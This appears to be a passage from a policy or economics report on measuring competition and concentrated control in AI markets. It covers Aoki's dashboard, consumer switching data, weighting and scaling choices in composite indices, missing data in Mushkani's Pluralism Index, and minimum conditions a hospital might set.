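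### Aoki's dashboard

In *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (2026), Reiko Aoki, of the Japan Fair Trade Commission and Hitotsubashi University, proposes a dashboard for digital markets, with AI as the main example. Its six indices cover market power, innovation, how easily companies can enter and grow, how much their market positions shift, customer switching, and access to strategic inputs. They are meant to show whether new companies can challenge the leaders and whether the leaders can shut them out.

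Hovenkamp (2026) gives a good reason to read market share and switching separately. In *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products*, he argues that shares are a less reliable sign of power in digital markets because they can shift abruptly when services are free, switching is easy and people use several services at once. His evidence includes the rise of DeepSeek and xAI's Grok. Schrepel and Auer (2026), in *Special Issue*, similarly warn that this year's share may be a poor guide to next year's when products change every few months.

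*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) has data that could be used in the switching index. It covers card payments by 174 million US consumers, about 2.9 per cent of whom were paying for a major AI service in April 2026. The main providers kept 20 to 45 per cent of their paying customers from one year to the next, a smaller share than many other subscription businesses keep. Switching rose around major model releases. Egan and colleagues conclude from this and other evidence that switching costs are low and competition is strong.

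Low retention alone would not prove that customers had moved to a rival, since some may have gone back to a free version or stopped using AI. The study also covers only consumers, nearly all of whom paid $30 a month or less. Retention among businesses needs to be measured separately, because cancelling a subscription is much easier than rebuilding a customer-service system around a new model.

Figures from earlier cases can fill in the rest of a trial dashboard. The measures here are only examples, and Aoki might choose others.

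| Index | Possible measure | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | HHI for tokens on OpenRouter | 1,149 |
| Entry and scaling | Developers offering the best performance at a given price | Up from two to eight in three years |
| Innovation | Quality-adjusted price of language models | Down nearly 80% in just over two years |
| Market mobility | Meta's share of open-model downloads | Apparently down from 30% to 5% |
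| Switching | Paying consumers who leave a provider within a year | 55–80% |
| Strategic inputs | Nvidia's share of AI chip sales | 83% |

The first five rows suggest a competitive market, but the last does not. An average would make the market look fairly competitive, even though a new developer that cannot get chips gains nothing from customers' willingness to switch. The dashboard shows this problem because it reports each measure separately.

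Aoki would let the weights on the indices differ between technologies and over time. This makes sense, because access to chips matters more to a company training a frontier model than to one selling a translation app. But if an authority used the weights to add up the six indices, the result would again be a composite, and it could change from year to year just because the weights had changed. The authority would need to recalculate earlier years with the new weights and publish both versions.

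### How weights change the answer

Suppose an analyst scores two systems from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean more concentrated control. The decision-authority score is the share of the six decisions listed earlier, from training to halting development, that one party can make alone.

| | Market share | Access | Decision authority | Equal weights | Half the weight on market share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
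| System A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| System B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

With equal weights, B is more concentrated. If market share gets half the weight and the other two a quarter each, A is. The calculation is a weighted average:

$$C = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + w_3 s_3, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1$$

The systems have the same decision-authority score, so only the weights on market share and access affect their order. A scores 0.4 more than B on market share and 0.5 less on access, so A ranks as more concentrated whenever the weight on market share is more than 1.25 times the weight on access. If decision authority keeps a third of the weight, raising the weight on market share from 33.3 to just over 37 per cent reverses the ranking, and few experts could defend choosing weights that precisely.

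An analyst can also change the weights by accident. If the index scored market share by revenue and by users separately, and the two scores were equal, an equal-weighted average of the four scores would give A 0.575 and B 0.50. Market share would then have half the weight, even if the analyst never meant to give it that much.

One way to compare A and B fairly is to try every possible set of weights. If all sets are equally likely, B is more concentrated in about 56 per cent of them and A in 44 per cent. The evidence therefore barely favours either, although scores of 0.53 and 0.50 suggest a real difference.

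The scale matters too. Suppose nine independent parties have access to a system and 99 is the most that any system has. On a simple proportional scale, the system scores 0.09 for openness. Mushkani (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, uses a logarithmic scale for counts, so that each extra one adds less than the one before:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\log(c + 1)}{\log(r + 1)}$$

Here $c$ is the count and $r$ is a high reference count, and Mushkani caps the score at 1.

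With $c = 9$ and $r = 99$, the score is log 10 / log 100, or 0.5. Subtracting each score from 1 gives a concentration of 0.91 on the first scale and 0.5 on the logarithmic one. The logarithmic scale seems better for access, because going from one independent party to two changes more than going from 98 to 99. Either way, the analyst has to choose the scale before seeing which system it favours.

### When data are missing

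Mushkani's AI Pluralism Index measures how far the people affected by AI can shape it. It gives credit for published evidence of participation, inclusion, transparency and accountability, including rules on fair API access and data export. Unlike the Power Disparity Index, it has pilot scores. Mushkani calculates each score in three ways: with unknown items counted as 0, left out, or counted as 1. The differences show how much each score depends on missing evidence.

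With the indicators that lacked evidence left out, OpenAI scored 0.32 and Anthropic 0.20. But Mushkani had evidence for only about 40 per cent of the indicators for OpenAI and 28 per cent for Anthropic, and the median for all providers was near 18 per cent. If the gaps were spread evenly over the four areas, OpenAI's true score could be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.73, and Anthropic's from 0.06 to 0.78. These ranges overlap, so the data do not show which company is more pluralistic.

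The same problem affects the two invented systems. If nobody knew who had decision authority over A, its equal-weighted score could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.67, which could put it above or below B's 0.53. Market share may also be uncertain because, as Thomas found, data covering the whole market are hard to get.

Leaving out unknown items means assuming that they resemble the known ones. This is a poor assumption about control, because a company has more reason to hide a partner's veto than to hide the absence of one. In Mushkani's index a high score is good, so counting unknowns as 0 is the cautious choice. Doing the same in a concentration index, where a high score means more concentrated control, would reward secrecy. Counting unknowns as 1 would be the cautious choice there, and would give developers a reason to publish their contracts.

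### Scores that companies can improve on paper

Companies may try to lower their concentration scores without giving up any control. Suppose B's developer approves a few dozen new organisations that hardly use the system, and B's access score falls from 0.7 to 0.5. B's equal-weighted average then falls from 0.53 to 0.47, below A's, even though its main users are no freer than before.

Weighting each organisation by its actual use would prevent this trick, but an outside auditor would have to check the developer's usage records. Mushkani acknowledges that companies could publish documents about practices they do not follow, and tries to limit this by requiring dated evidence and giving more credit for independent audits. These rules make the measure much harder to inflate than a count of press releases.

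Tests of what users can do are harder to fake than documents. If independent engineers can move a real application to another provider in a week, the developer's stated policy on openness matters little. Such tests cost more than reading policies, so the index's maintainers could test a random sample of systems each year, without telling developers in advance which ones they had picked.

### A single point of control

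A low average can also hide one party's control over a critical decision. Suppose system C scores 0.2 for market share and 0.1 for access, and a single party controls only one of its six decisions. Its decision-authority score is 1/6, or 0.17, and its average is 0.16, far below A's and B's. But if that decision is withdrawal, that party could shut the system down at any time. The average obscures this because the withdrawal decision is averaged first with the other five decisions, and then with the scores for market share and access.

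A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, makes it harder for a good score to offset a bad one. The analyst first converts each concentration score into an openness score by subtracting it from 1. A's openness is then the cube root of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.43, and B's is the cube root of 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.45. A is now the more concentrated system, although the weights are still equal, because its concentration score of 0.8 for market share has a larger effect on the result.

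The geometric mean barely helps with C, which still scores 0.16 for concentration. The power to withdraw the system was already scored as a small number before the scores were multiplied, so no formula can recover it from the three scores. The analyst has to report it separately.

### Composite scores and minimum conditions

The best argument for a composite index is that people will notice it, while a table with 936 entries would probably get less attention. Kim and colleagues point to the Human Development Index, which helped widen a debate about national income to include health and education. They also cite a transparency index for AI developers, who became more transparent on average after it was introduced.

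A composite with fixed weights can also show change over time, even if the weights are imperfect. Kim and colleagues want to use their index to see which way power is moving. They do not want it to reach zero, since they think some differences in power are appropriate, such as governments having more power than companies to regulate.

Even a trend can mislead. Suppose A's market-share score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 while the number of decisions that one party can settle alone rises from three to four. A's average falls from 0.50 to 0.42, so a newspaper could truthfully report that control had become less concentrated. But if the fourth decision is whether to keep the system running, users might think control had become more concentrated.

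Minimum conditions avoid this, because success on one cannot make up for failure on another. A hospital choosing an AI system might require the following:

- A replacement has passed the hospital's own tests and can take over within a day.
- No company or government can cut off both the system and the replacement.
- The hospital can export its records in a form that the replacement can use.

System C would fail, however low its average, if the hospital had no replacement for it. The conditions don't need weights, and the hospital can test the first and third itself. The second is harder to test because it requires checking contracts, ownership and export law.

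Conditions also have drawbacks. A limit of 0.75 on every score would reject A and accept B, but a limit of 0.65 would reject both. A developer that improved a score from 0.99 to 0.80 would get no credit under either limit. Conditions so strict that every system failed would not help anyone choose.

A threshold is still easier to justify than a weight. The hospital can work out how long it could treat patients without the system and set its limit accordingly. To set a weight, it would have to decide how much extra market concentration it would accept in return for wider access, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle that.

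Mushkani recommends that buyers set minimums for the score in each area and for the share of indicators with evidence, and says researchers following trends can use the average with its full range of uncertainty. Both methods would suit a concentration index. A regulator could publish the average each year with unchanged weights and list next to it every minimum that was not met.
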